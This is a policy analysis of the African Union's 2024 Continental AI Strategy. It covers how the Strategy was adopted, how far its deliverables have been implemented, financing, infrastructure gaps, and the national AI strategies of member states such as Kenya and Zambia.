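# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy since 2024: implementation, reception and criticism

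## What did the African Union endorse in 2024, and what was it for?

In July 2024, African Union (AU) ministers endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a plan for developing, using and governing AI across the AU's 55 member states between 2025 and 2030. The Strategy is not a treaty and places no legal duty on any state. The AU expects governments to turn it into national strategies, laws and institutions, a process it calls domestication. The first phase of that work ends in December 2026, and a review should follow in 2027.

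The Strategy's purpose is disputed. It reads as a development plan, but the AU finished it during UN negotiations on digital policy, and the head of the AU's secretariat described it as a tool for those negotiations. If the AU mainly wanted a negotiating brief, a shortage of national AI laws two years later is a much smaller failure than if it wanted a plan for governments to follow.

### The route through the AU

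Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023) describes the Assembly of heads of state and government as the AU's supreme organ, which decides by consensus or by vote. Below it is the Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, usually foreign ministers. Ministers with a particular portfolio sit on specialised technical committees, which send their conclusions to the Council. The AU Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, is responsible for implementing what the states decide.

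The idea of a common African stance on AI came from one of these technical committees. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace it to a 2019 meeting of communications ministers in Sharm El Sheikh, who asked member states to set up a working group. The group first met in February 2021, with Egypt in the chair, and then went quiet. In May 2022 word came that AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, was drafting a strategy together with an AU panel on emerging technologies. Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether this was the same process or a rival one. (AUDA-NEPAD went on to publish a separate AI roadmap in February 2025.)

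The African Union's communications committee planned to meet online from 11 to 13 June 2024, with sessions for experts on the first two days and for ministers on the last, according to an AU notice. The ministers endorsed the Strategy unanimously on 13 June, according to the AU's announcement that day, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). It then went to the Executive Council, which met in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said in an interview on 19 July that the Council had approved it the day before, as reported in CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of regulation, instead dates the Strategy's adoption to 17 June, which matches neither meeting.

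### What endorsement creates, and what it doesn't

In one line of the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), the record of the Accra session, the Council "endorses" the Strategy and its companion, the African Digital Compact, which covers digital policy more broadly. Earlier in the same text, the Council stressed that nothing in the decision should have "financial, legal and structural implications" for the Union.

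That clause looks like a standing formula for whatever the technical committees send up, and probably wasn't a deliberate attempt by ministers to weaken the AI Strategy. The Council used nearly the same sentence five months earlier, in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), and the July decision also deals with youth policy, the African Games and a proposed credit rating agency. The clause still has consequences. The Council also recalled a moratorium on new AU bodies and told the committees not to adopt structures or budgets without going through the proper organs. The Strategy provides for an AI advisory board, among other new bodies, and endorsement alone gave none of them a budget or a legal existence.

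The AU has limited power to make rules that bind its member states. In the European Union, a regulation binds every member state and applies directly in its courts. Olivier, in *The role of African Union law in integrating Africa*, found that the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, contains no direct references to enforceable action and few indirect ones. Most of the Act's objectives are promises to promote or advance something. Olivier did think the AU was slowly moving towards binding powers, and the Act lets it intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but that exception doesn't cover AI policy. The AU can also write treaties, as it did in 2014 with the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, but these bind only the states that ratify them. Yilma and Wodajo find no clear path in the Strategy towards a treaty or any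 other legislation.

### What is in it

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building capabilities (such as electricity, computing power and skills), cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. It divides these into fifteen action areas. Most are about getting AI built and adopted in government, farming, schools, hospitals, small firms and start-ups, and about the datasets, training and research this would need. Only a few are mainly about rules, covering governance and regulation, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security. The fourteenth is about Africa's part in global AI governance.

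The Strategy leaves most of the work to national governments. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating it, which they are to do by writing and implementing their own national AI strategies. They should also declare AI a national priority, find domestic money for it and develop regulation for advanced systems. The Commission supports them by coordinating among states, representing the continent abroad, raising funds and monitoring progress, with an AI readiness index and a public dashboard among its planned tools. It is also expected to produce a five-year implementation plan, research AI's long-term risks to African societies and hold an annual conference on AI safety and security. The need for an implementation plan suggests that the Strategy was far from ready to execute in July 2024.

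The Strategy and the Executive Council's endorsement of it differ on who should fund AI development. The Strategy calls for relying mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent keeps control of its own capabilities. In its endorsement, the Executive Council called on multilateral lenders, development partners and the private sector to find the resources, naming the World Bank and two African banks.

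The Strategy schedules preparatory work for 2024 and Phase 1 for 2025 and 2026. In Phase 1, the AU and its members should start on all the activities, above all governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and staff training. Phase 2, which consists of the core projects, builds on a midterm review in 2027 and starts in 2028. Many summaries wrongly date the start of Phase 2 to 2027. A 2028 start leaves at most three years for the core projects before the Strategy's period ends in 2030.

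### A plan or a negotiating brief?

In the spring and summer of 2024, UN member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they planned to adopt at a summit in New York that September. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, told the Executive Council in Accra that, once it adopted them, the Strategy and the African Digital Compact would serve as "advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the UN negotiations (Faki Mahamat, 2024, *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*). He described no other use for them in that speech.

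Yilma and Wodajo, legal scholars at Leeds and ETH Zurich, base their reading on this passage. They infer that the AU's primary aim was to add an African voice to a global framework, and that governing AI within Africa was secondary at best. They even say that the Strategy was not meant to be a permanent policy document and can hardly count as a governance instrument. Their case also rests on timing. The idea dated from 2019, but in their account the AU began serious work only once the UN process was under way, and wrote most of the current text between April and July 2024, in a rushed and opaque way. If they are right about April, the drafters had even less time, since ministers approved the Strategy in mid-June.

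They also cite the Council's requests to member states, but they overstate this evidence. They list three requests: to support the implementation of both texts, to have diplomats at the UN press for the African Digital Compact's recommendations in the Global Digital Compact talks, and to take an active part in global negotiations on AI governance while promoting the Strategy. The African Union's record includes a fourth, on ensuring access to energy, which is unrelated to diplomacy. More importantly, the request about the Global Digital Compact mentions only the African Digital Compact, not the AI Strategy. The Council asked governments to promote the Strategy in global AI talks generally, and did not mention the September deadline.

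The Council's instructions to the Commission also support both readings. The Commission was to send the two texts to the UN Secretary-General, which fits the negotiating reading. It was also to organise an African conference on AI in 2025 and develop further AI strategies for sectors such as education, health and agriculture. Neither the sector strategies nor the 2027 midterm review would be needed for negotiations at the UN. In the foreword, Abou-Zeid urges countries to speed up domestic adoption and does not mention the UN talks.

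Yilma and Wodajo themselves acknowledge that parts of the Strategy read as a framework for national strategies, while others, such as the proposals for regional ethics and advisory boards, imply something more ambitious. They criticize the AU for never choosing between these aims. That criticism seems right, and it is easier to defend than the claim that diplomacy was the main purpose. The UN calendar explains when the AU finished the Strategy much better than it explains what the drafters put in it.

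### Did it influence anything?

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Its main results on AI were two new institutions, an international scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the Strategy did much to shape this. AI was one of many subjects in the Compact, and an agreement to create two bodies left hardly any room for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki had spoken of. They also doubt that the AU had a distinct position. In their view, much of the Strategy follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations, and they note that its drafters attended a dialogue in March 2024 with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. They base their doubt about the Strategy's influence on the finished Compact. Comparing its successive drafts with the AU's proposals would be a stronger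 test, but they do not do this.

Spiniello takes a more favourable view in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, an October 2026 article on an international law blog. She criticises the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of digital power, in which the United States, China and the European Union each export a model and everyone else mainly receives one. Spiniello accepts that this account explains why decisions made in Washington, Beijing and Brussels have effects abroad. But she argues that recognising only three centres can reproduce the inequality the account is supposed to explain, because it misses priorities that arise elsewhere. She treats the Strategy as one part of a wider body of AU texts, including the Malabo Convention, and as an example of how states can agree on priorities and coordinate positions before negotiations reach their final stages. On this view, coordination is itself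 a way of exercising influence, so looking for African phrases in the final agreement is too narrow a test.

For the Global Digital Compact, even this gentler standard makes the AU look somewhat better than it should. The UN published a first draft in April 2024 and the Executive Council acted in mid-July, so Africa's governments settled their text three months into the negotiations and two months before they ended. Spiniello's argument works better for later negotiations, where a common text already exists. Under the Strategy's plans for using the text this way, the Commission is to run a high-level coordination mechanism, hold workshops to build common positions before major global events, and train diplomats. The Strategy says these measures are needed because AI meetings mostly take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and African governments often lack the technical expertise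 to follow the discussion or don't hear about the event at all.

It is harder to say how far coordination can make up for a lack of economic weight. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* makes the standard objection that influence over rules tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. The EU can export its standards because companies want access to its market, and the AU has no equivalent leverage. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) likewise describes Western states and companies dominating the frameworks and often sidelining other countries' priorities. Musoni and Mabika's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* is more optimistic, saying that Africa went from bystander to active participant in the global debate in 2025. But according to iAfrica (2026), a 2026 report by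 the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and the French development agency AFD found that Africa's regulatory capacity had grown significantly without giving it meaningful influence over global AI rules.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was an obvious occasion to use the Strategy in diplomacy. It grew out of the same Compact that Faki had wanted to influence, and was meant to widen a debate in which countries with less AI capacity have had little say. Spiniello reports that participants came from across the world. It is still unclear what the AU or African governments proposed there, or whether they arrived with a common position, so the meeting is not yet evidence for either side. Some ideas about African needs did reach the UN in writing. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asked for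 firm prohibitions grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to develop computing power in the Global South. But the Center is a think tank, and Spiniello's argument depends on governments agreeing on such demands before they negotiate.

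## What have AU bodies delivered since, and who has paid?

The Strategy lists things for AU bodies to produce, so it is easier to check as a work plan than as a negotiating brief. Of the ten items in the table, only the expert group on peace and security clearly exists as of early December 2026, with Phase 1 nearly over. Six are marked "unconfirmed" because it is unclear whether the AU has produced them. The Commission may have drafts or internal groups that it hasn't publicised.

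| Deliverable | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | Carry out the Strategy in states with very different capabilities | AU releases treat it as existing; no published or costed version has turned up |
| AI advisory board | Research governance and give states technical help | Unconfirmed |
| Regional AI ethics board | Review applications from groups that want to build large new AI systems | Unconfirmed |
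| Ethics guidelines | Adapt AI ethics to African conditions | Unconfirmed |
| AI readiness index | Track states' progress on their own priorities | Unconfirmed |
| Monitoring portal | Show continental progress on a public dashboard | Unconfirmed |
| Financing strategy | Fund the Strategy and support national ones | Unconfirmed |
| Regional fund for responsible AI | Pool development, private and philanthropic money | Not in place in April 2026 |
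| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Train officials and discuss solutions | No sign of one; AU leaders created a general AI conference in February 2026 |
| Expert group on peace and security | Assess AI's effects on peace and security | Exists since March 2025 |

Even the expert group came about largely independently of the Strategy. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, asked for it on 13 June 2024, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was five weeks before the Executive Council endorsed the Strategy. The group began in March 2025 and met in Nairobi that December. It has a four-year term and should report every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. AU documents sometimes call it simply the Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence, so it is easy to mistake for the Strategy's advisory board,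 which has a much wider remit.

In February 2026 the Assembly decided to hold an AI for Africa Conference every year, after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. The conference could include sessions on safety, but it is a looser match to the Strategy, which planned an event dedicated to safety.

The AU has moved further on data. The Strategy also called for a regional instrument on sharing data and moving it across borders. The Commission held a four-day workshop in December 2025 to finalise frameworks on both subjects, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025). But this work belongs to the AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework. The AU says that by April 2025 it was giving technical help to 22 of the 35 countries interested in that framework. It seems to deliver more where an older programme already has a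 method and willing governments.

### The implementation plan

The plan is the most important item in the table because it should settle who does what, when and at what cost. The Strategy's passage on mobilising resources contains no figures.

The drafters apparently meant to include an implementation plan but then postponed it. The contents page of the African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024), circulated in May for validation, lists the headings "Implementation Plan of AI Strategy" and "Summary of Actions and Outcomes". The final version, from July, has neither heading and leaves the Commission to write the plan later, though its passage on monitoring still refers to "this Strategy and Implementation Plan".

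On 28 August, six weeks after the endorsement, the African Union (2024) announced that a five-year implementation plan and a "Call for Action" complemented the Strategy. The call for action is a section of the Strategy itself. The AU mentioned the plan again in April 2025, in its account of a speech by Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, the new chairperson of the Commission, at an AI summit in Kigali. According to that account, the AU was already supporting member states through the plan. *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025), a report by the Ethiopian news agency ENA, repeated the claim on 4 April.

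These statements are weak evidence that a separate plan exists. The April list of what the plan covers closely follows the August list, from harmonised national strategies to laws against bias and misuse, but omits infrastructure, datasets and computing. Neither release includes a cost, a deadline or a link to the plan. Six weeks would also have been very little time to produce a document that has to allow for the differences between 55 states. The most likely explanation is that the AU's press office was using the phrase for the Strategy's own list of actions, although the Commission could have an internal plan.

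Without published costs, donors can pick the projects they like, and nobody can tell which ones lack money. The reviewers in 2027 would also have no milestones to measure against, and possibly no readiness index.

### What has anyone committed to?

AUDA-NEPAD published its roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, in February 2025. The full title links the roadmap to Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, but not to the Strategy. However, a standard sentence in the front matter describes the contents as knowledge "featured in the Continental Strategy". This may be a remnant of the strategy that AUDA-NEPAD was drafting in 2022, or a loose reference to the AU's text. The roadmap can't oblige governments to legislate or spend, because AUDA-NEPAD is a development agency.

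The Kigali summit in April 2025 produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known proposal is an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources. The Declaration is a political statement and doesn't oblige anyone to pay into the fund. The AU's release on Youssouf's speech at the summit mentions neither the Declaration nor the fund.

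In May 2025 the Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank, held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from over 40 African countries. The closing communiqué declared AI a strategic priority and committed participants to jointly develop infrastructure, datasets, computing power, skills and research, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). The AU's summary of the communiqué includes no sums, dates or division of labour. Holding policy dialogues was one of the Commission's smaller tasks under the Strategy, so the event counts as delivery of that item. The organisers planned another dialogue for the AU summit in February 2026.

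The Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on 17 February 2026. It covers infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups and, more sensitively, "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks", according to the African Union (2026). At the signing, Google announced AI training for public officials, a goal to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030, and free access to its AI products Gemini Pro and NotebookLM. These are the most tangible offers in the sequence, but the AU presented them as initiatives "aligned with" the partnership, so they may not be terms of the memorandum. The AU named no sum of money.

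The Peace and Security Council gave the Commission much more to do on 16 April 2026. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers asked it to:

- speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, to finance infrastructure and start-ups
- explore setting up an African centre of excellence on AI
- finish a study of AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development, along with a Common African Position on the subject
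- gradually build AI tools into the AU's early warning system for conflicts.

The ministers set no deadlines and provided no budget. They attached the words "following due process" to both the fund and the centre, which recalls the Executive Council's 2024 moratorium on new bodies. The Council had first requested the study in June 2024, "as soon as possible", and was still waiting for it 22 months later.

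The ministers also asked member states to implement the Strategy faster, a request with political weight but no legal force.

By this point several AU bodies were working on AI under separate mandates. Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), a commentary on the April session, warns of policy fragmentation across the AU system. For example, the Strategy proposed one fund, the Kigali Declaration proposed another, and the Peace and Security Council asked for a third without explaining how it related to the other two.

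### Money proposed, promised and paid

No payment into any of these three funds is publicly known. The Peace and Security Council's request suggests that the AU had no working AI fund of its own in April 2026, almost two years after the endorsement.

The largest initiative with institutional backing is AI 10 Billion, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. At the launch, the African Development Bank (2026) spoke of mobilising up to $10 billion by 2035 and creating 40 million jobs. In October, UNDP (2026) described the goal as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade and contributing to 25 million jobs, but did not explain why the jobs figure was lower.

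"Orchestrating" is probably the accurate word. UNDP argues that governments, development lenders and private investors already have the capital and need a shared focus. The two institutions plan to analyse each country's opportunities, prepare projects for financing and then bring investors together. They will begin with five countries and aim to reach twenty by the end of 2027. The $10 billion target therefore includes other investors' money as well as their own, and UNDP didn't say in its October statement how much anyone has committed or spent.

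Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has a separate proposal for a confusingly similar sum. Odoh (2026), in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*, reported on 4 November that Adesina wanted a $10 billion fund for AI and other frontier technology to anchor an effort to raise $50 billion over ten years. He made the proposal in a conference speech and, having left the bank, can't commit its money.

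Some outside support has come as computing time. In February 2026 the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a UNDP body, and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium, announced 1.5 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, for 130 African innovators. *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (AI Hub for Sustainable Development, 2026) places the offer under the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme for Africa. The total equals about 170 chips running continuously for a year, or roughly 11,500 hours per recipient. That could make a difference to a start-up working on speech recognition in a local language, but the total is far too little to change the continent's position in computing.

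Private investment is larger, but it reaches few countries. Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said at the May 2025 dialogue that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of that year. In November 2026 the African Development Bank warned that Africa was gaining only limited benefits from the worldwide investment boom in AI and computing (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

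It is unclear how much African governments themselves budget for AI. In the Strategy, the AU noted that some had funded national institutes, university centres and start-ups, but it gave no amounts. It called financing from Africa's private sector insignificant. The AU planned a monitoring system that would collect national budgets and funding figures. Until it publishes such data, nobody can tell whether the Strategy's preference for African funding has had any effect.

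### Electricity, connections, computers and staff

About 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to ISS's *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*, an analysis written after the April 2026 session. The continent has only 3% of the world's electricity generation and installed capacity. South Africa and North Africa, with less than a fifth of the population, account for 65% of that. The largest language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, which most African grids can't reliably supply. Many of the Strategy's own examples, such as diagnosing crop diseases from photographs, need much less power where they are used, but still require a charged phone and often a connection.

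Estimates of internet access in Africa differ widely. ISS puts access at 34% of Africans in 2023, compared with 66% worldwide, while the Strategy says half of Africa's people were online. The AU's planned dashboard would need an agreed baseline, because a difference this large could hide several years of progress or suggest progress that hadn't happened.

Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, said in May 2025 that Africa had about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Amani Africa gave the same figure in April 2026. Both may rest on the same older estimate, so they don't show whether the share changed in between. Mataboge put Africa's share of the world's AI talent at 3% and warned that emigration was reducing it further.

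Closing these gaps would cost far more than any of the AI funds could provide. ISS estimates that African infrastructure needs $130 billion to $170 billion a year and receives $80 billion, a shortfall of $50 billion to $90 billion. The AI 10 Billion target of $1 billion a year equals 1% to 2% of that shortfall. Adesina's $50 billion, spread over ten years, would equal 6% to 10%. These funds don't aim to build national grids, but much of what they pay for will depend on grids that others must finance.

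AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, according to a July 2026 IMF paper reported in Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). Without those improvements, the gain could be negligible. This is a good reason for the AU to put ordinary infrastructure ahead of specialised AI projects when the two compete for funding.

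It is unclear how many people at the Commission work on AI. The Strategy admits that the AU needs to build its internal capacity, and the few available details suggest a small team. Souhila Amazouz, who coordinated the technical work on the Strategy in 2024, was also a contact for the 2025 dialogue and moderated one of its panels. In December 2025 Amazouz opened the workshop on data frameworks as officer in charge of the whole Information Society Division. If the same few officials run all these processes, that would help explain the slow delivery.

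### Can policy attract the missing capacity?

The AU may have published an ambitious plan because of these shortages. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) studied 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that the AU rarely hides the continent's weaknesses. In 2020, for instance, it set a goal of digital access for everyone by 2030 while noting that nearly 300 million Africans lived more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection. Turobov concludes that the AU treats missing capacity as a reason to act and uses its vision "to provoke capacity into being".

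This is a convincing description of AU rhetoric, though most of the 99 documents are broader digital policies or communiqués rather than AI policies. Because the documents end in 2024, they can't show whether the method works. Turobov also has doubts, warning that a vision can drift from what institutions can enforce and pay for. He proposes the Strategy's near-term targets for 2025 as the decisive test. That is slightly too strict, since Phase 1 runs to the end of 2026, but the extra year is almost over.

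The results so far give the theory limited support. The best evidence for it is Google's memorandum, because the AU says the Strategy guided that partnership. The other two large offers might well have gone ahead without the Strategy. UNDP and the African Development Bank base the case for AI 10 Billion on the bank's own research into productivity, and Italy offered computing time under its own Africa programme.

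A simpler explanation for the AU's output is that publishing strategies and holding summits are among the few things an organisation with little binding power and little money can do cheaply. If the AU were deliberately using policy to attract resources, it should have produced a costed plan, a financing strategy and a working fund first, because investors need to know what they would be paying for. Those are among the items it has been slowest to show. Publishing a costed plan would be good evidence for Turobov's reading.

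### Outside help and dependence

African governments can't close a gap of this size quickly from their own budgets, so refusing outside help would mostly leave them with less of everything. Training civil servants and giving researchers computing time are useful even if the donor leaves, because people keep the skills. The AU has also relied on outside expertise since the Strategy was drafted, when UNESCO gave technical support.

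ISS warns that African AI already relies on American, Chinese and European companies and on data centres in the Middle East. Whoever owns that infrastructure could use it for commercial or political pressure, and sensitive health, financial and security data may pass through it. ISS therefore calls investment by African states and companies the only way to achieve meaningful sovereignty. The Strategy states much the same preference. But ISS's estimate of the shortfall shows why this will be slow, and ISS offers little guidance on what governments should accept in the meantime.

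The kind of help matters more than whether it comes from abroad. A government can replace free chatbot access fairly easily, but moving its records out of one company's cloud, or undoing rules that a company helped to shape, is much harder. The policy and governance part of the Google memorandum therefore deserves more scrutiny than the free software, since Google sells products that African AI laws may have to regulate. The partnership is also in tension with other AU positions. Two months after the signing, the Peace and Security Council endorsed policies that support keeping data in Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code, which would be awkward for Google because its leading models are proprietary. Publishing the memorandum in full would let outsiders check whether the Commission kept its freedom to pursue those policies.

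## Do governments follow the continental plan, and can anyone hold them to it?

About fifteen of the AU's 55 member states had a national AI strategy or policy by early December 2026, compared with six on the AU's list in July 2024. The AU made national strategies a priority for Phase 1, which ends in December 2026, and some 40 governments will probably not have one by then. The AU can't compel governments to write a strategy or carry it out.

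### Counting national strategies

In the Strategy's 2024 annex, the African Union listed six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. In spring 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance counted at least eight, plus five countries that had a draft or were working on one. Zambia, Lesotho and Kenya had published strategies in the previous six months, and Egypt had published a second edition.

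CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts at least thirteen African countries with AI strategies in its July 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*. Its list adds Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zambia to the AU's six. However, CIPIT took the number from Okolo and Raji, whose count, as of July 2025, included draft policies. CIPIT also left out Côte d'Ivoire, although it analyses that country's strategy later in the report. Zimbabwe has since launched a strategy for 2026 to 2030. Adding those two countries brings the total to fifteen, though some of the strategies may still be drafts.

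Other counts are harder to reconcile. The Standard newspaper's March 2026 article *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* calls Kenya the 16th African country to adopt a national AI policy. But Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, when the Global Center had found only about half that many.

Counts of national AI strategies differ mainly over what qualifies. Yilma and Wodajo list a Ghanaian strategy from 2022, yet two years later the AU still placed Ghana among the countries taking steps towards a policy. Ethiopia's Council of Ministers endorsed an AI "policy" in 2024, which a strict count of strategies would exclude. Tanzania has national guidelines for AI in education and a policy framework for AI in health, according to CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), but its national strategy is still in preparation. Most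 totals therefore leave Tanzania out, even though its teachers and hospitals may get more use from these sector rules than from a general strategy.

South Africa is the most conspicuous absence from CIPIT's list of thirteen, even though the list includes drafts. In 2024 the AU said the country was addressing AI together with other emerging technologies and had taken significant steps towards an AI policy. The list is based on data from July 2025, so South Africa's position may have changed since.

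Gabon could be the next country to adopt a national AI strategy. Experts met in Libreville from 28 to 30 September 2026, with UNDP support, and identified 22 challenges and made 36 recommendations. These were explicitly not yet a strategy, according to *Stratégie IA* (2026), a report on the news site Gabonactu. Just two months later, officials and development partners had reviewed a draft and the government was moving to finalise it, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). The AU wants governments to base their strategies on open public consultation. Unless Gabon also consulted more widely, a three-day expert meeting and a review by officials and development partners fall short of that.

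The AU also relies on regional economic communities to carry out its policies. The East African Community has the most advanced regional text, a draft AI strategy for 2026 to 2031. In March 2026, its ministers adopted a declaration supporting national policies aligned with a regional framework. In May, experts from all eight member countries met in Kampala to validate the draft before sending it to ministers. The concept note lists the AU's Strategy among the frameworks the draft should align with (Okitela, *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*). The draft was still before ministers on 17 November (Whitehead 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*), and the Community has not yet adopted it.

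### Kenya and Zambia against the AU's requests

A government can publish an AI strategy and still ignore most of what the AU asked for. The AU wants open consultation, independent institutions to oversee AI and enforce standards, and "redress and remedy" for people wronged by AI systems. It also expects governments to track their progress, including budgets, funding and specific targets. Kenya and Zambia are a reasonable test because both published their strategies after the AU endorsed its own.

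| The AU's request | Kenya, 2025–2030 | Zambia, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Interviews, focus groups, town halls, online surveys and validation workshops | Consultations with "diverse stakeholders" |
| Independent oversight | Steering committee under the ICT ministry; a new regulator exists only in a bill | Advisory AI council; wider remit for the existing communications regulator |
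| Redress | No dedicated route identified | No dedicated route identified |
| Budget | 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion), with financing unresolved | No total identified |
| Targets | Performance indicators for each theme | Goals for the first 100 days, first year and second year |

Kenya does better on consultation and targets. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists a working group, a steering committee and validation workshops with officials and people from the AI sector. The Global Center praises some of Kenya's recommendations for setting deadlines, including one to establish AI hubs in special economic zones. It also warns that consultations in the region tend to reach only a few elite groups. Town halls and surveys should help, but the number of people who took part matters more than the range of methods the government used.

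Neither country has the independent oversight the AU wants. Kenya's ICT ministry leads AI policy, promotes the industry and chairs the steering committee. A new Cabinet committee should improve coordination, but it is part of the government it would supervise. Zambia's council is meant to advise the government. The country's communications regulator comes closer to what the AU describes, because Zambia's strategy extends the regulator's mandate to AI regulation and ethical compliance.

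Independence matters because governments can misuse AI too, and a committee chaired by a minister is unlikely to investigate them when they do. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe how networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags and AI-generated images during Kenya's 2024 tax protests. They attribute this to the state and recommend national oversight mechanisms that can enforce rules on governments as well as companies.

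People seeking redress in both countries depend mostly on older law. Kenya's constitution protects privacy, dignity and equality, and the country has a data protection regulator. These protections could cover a lender's discriminatory algorithm, for example, but the person affected would first have to know that an algorithm had made the decision. The AU's proposed public registers of AI systems, with instructions for complaints, would help people find this out. Other countries have this gap too. When Zimbabwe launched its strategy, a UN official called for accessible redress and independent oversight, according to United Nations in Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*.

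Kenya at least launched its national AI strategy with an implementation budget, which Kimani (2025) reported as 152 billion shillings in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. That is more than the AI 10 Billion initiative aims to mobilise for the whole continent in a year. A year after the launch, The Standard wrote that the government had yet to fully resolve how to pay for the strategy.

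Zambia has little time to carry out its strategy, which expires at the end of 2026. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) also gives the period as 2025 to 2027. The Global Center considered the goals far too ambitious for two years because they depend on reliable electricity and better internet access. Khoza's *Zambia taps Finland to speed up national AI strategy* (2025) reported that Finland was still offering technical assistance with the strategy in November 2025, about a year before its end date. In June 2026, Lusaka Times (2026) reported that a Dr Lamin had warned, at an event about a new assessment of the country's readiness, that having a strategy should not be mistaken for institutional readiness.

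### Citing the plan and following it

Zambia's strategy lists the AU's Strategy among the frameworks the country is committed to, alongside UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles. Kenya's strategy resembles the AU's in its priority sectors and phased approach. Neither fact shows much influence, because a reference is easy to include and almost any government writing an AI strategy would choose health, farming and education. Kenya also meets more of the AU's requests than Zambia does, so an explicit commitment does not reliably indicate compliance.

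UNESCO may have had more practical influence than the AU on how African governments prepare their AI strategies. Kenya based its strategy partly on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a structured review of a country's laws, institutions and skills. Zimbabwe used it too, Tanzania has completed an assessment, Uganda is working on one, and Zambia is piloting a revised version. Ministries could use UNESCO's tool straight away, while the AU was still planning its readiness index.

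Nobody outside a country can make its government follow the Strategy. Under the AU's monitoring plan, member states evaluate their own progress and the AU coordinates. The AU set no reporting deadline and no penalty for failing to report. Comparing countries publicly might have put some pressure on governments, but that depends on the index and a dashboard. A Kenyan court can apply the constitution or the Data Protection Act to an AI system, but it has no comparable basis for ordering the government to follow a non-binding AU plan.

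Donors probably have more leverage, because they help pay for the drafting. The EU and Germany financed Kenya's strategy, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*. Kenya's Ministry of ICT also thanked British and Canadian agencies for support. Zambia had help from the Tony Blair Institute, Finland and a US-funded programme. Germany's development agency supports the East African Community's work. A government that needs a second grant has a reason to listen to its donors, though this doesn't mean that they dictated the contents.

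### From strategies to draft laws

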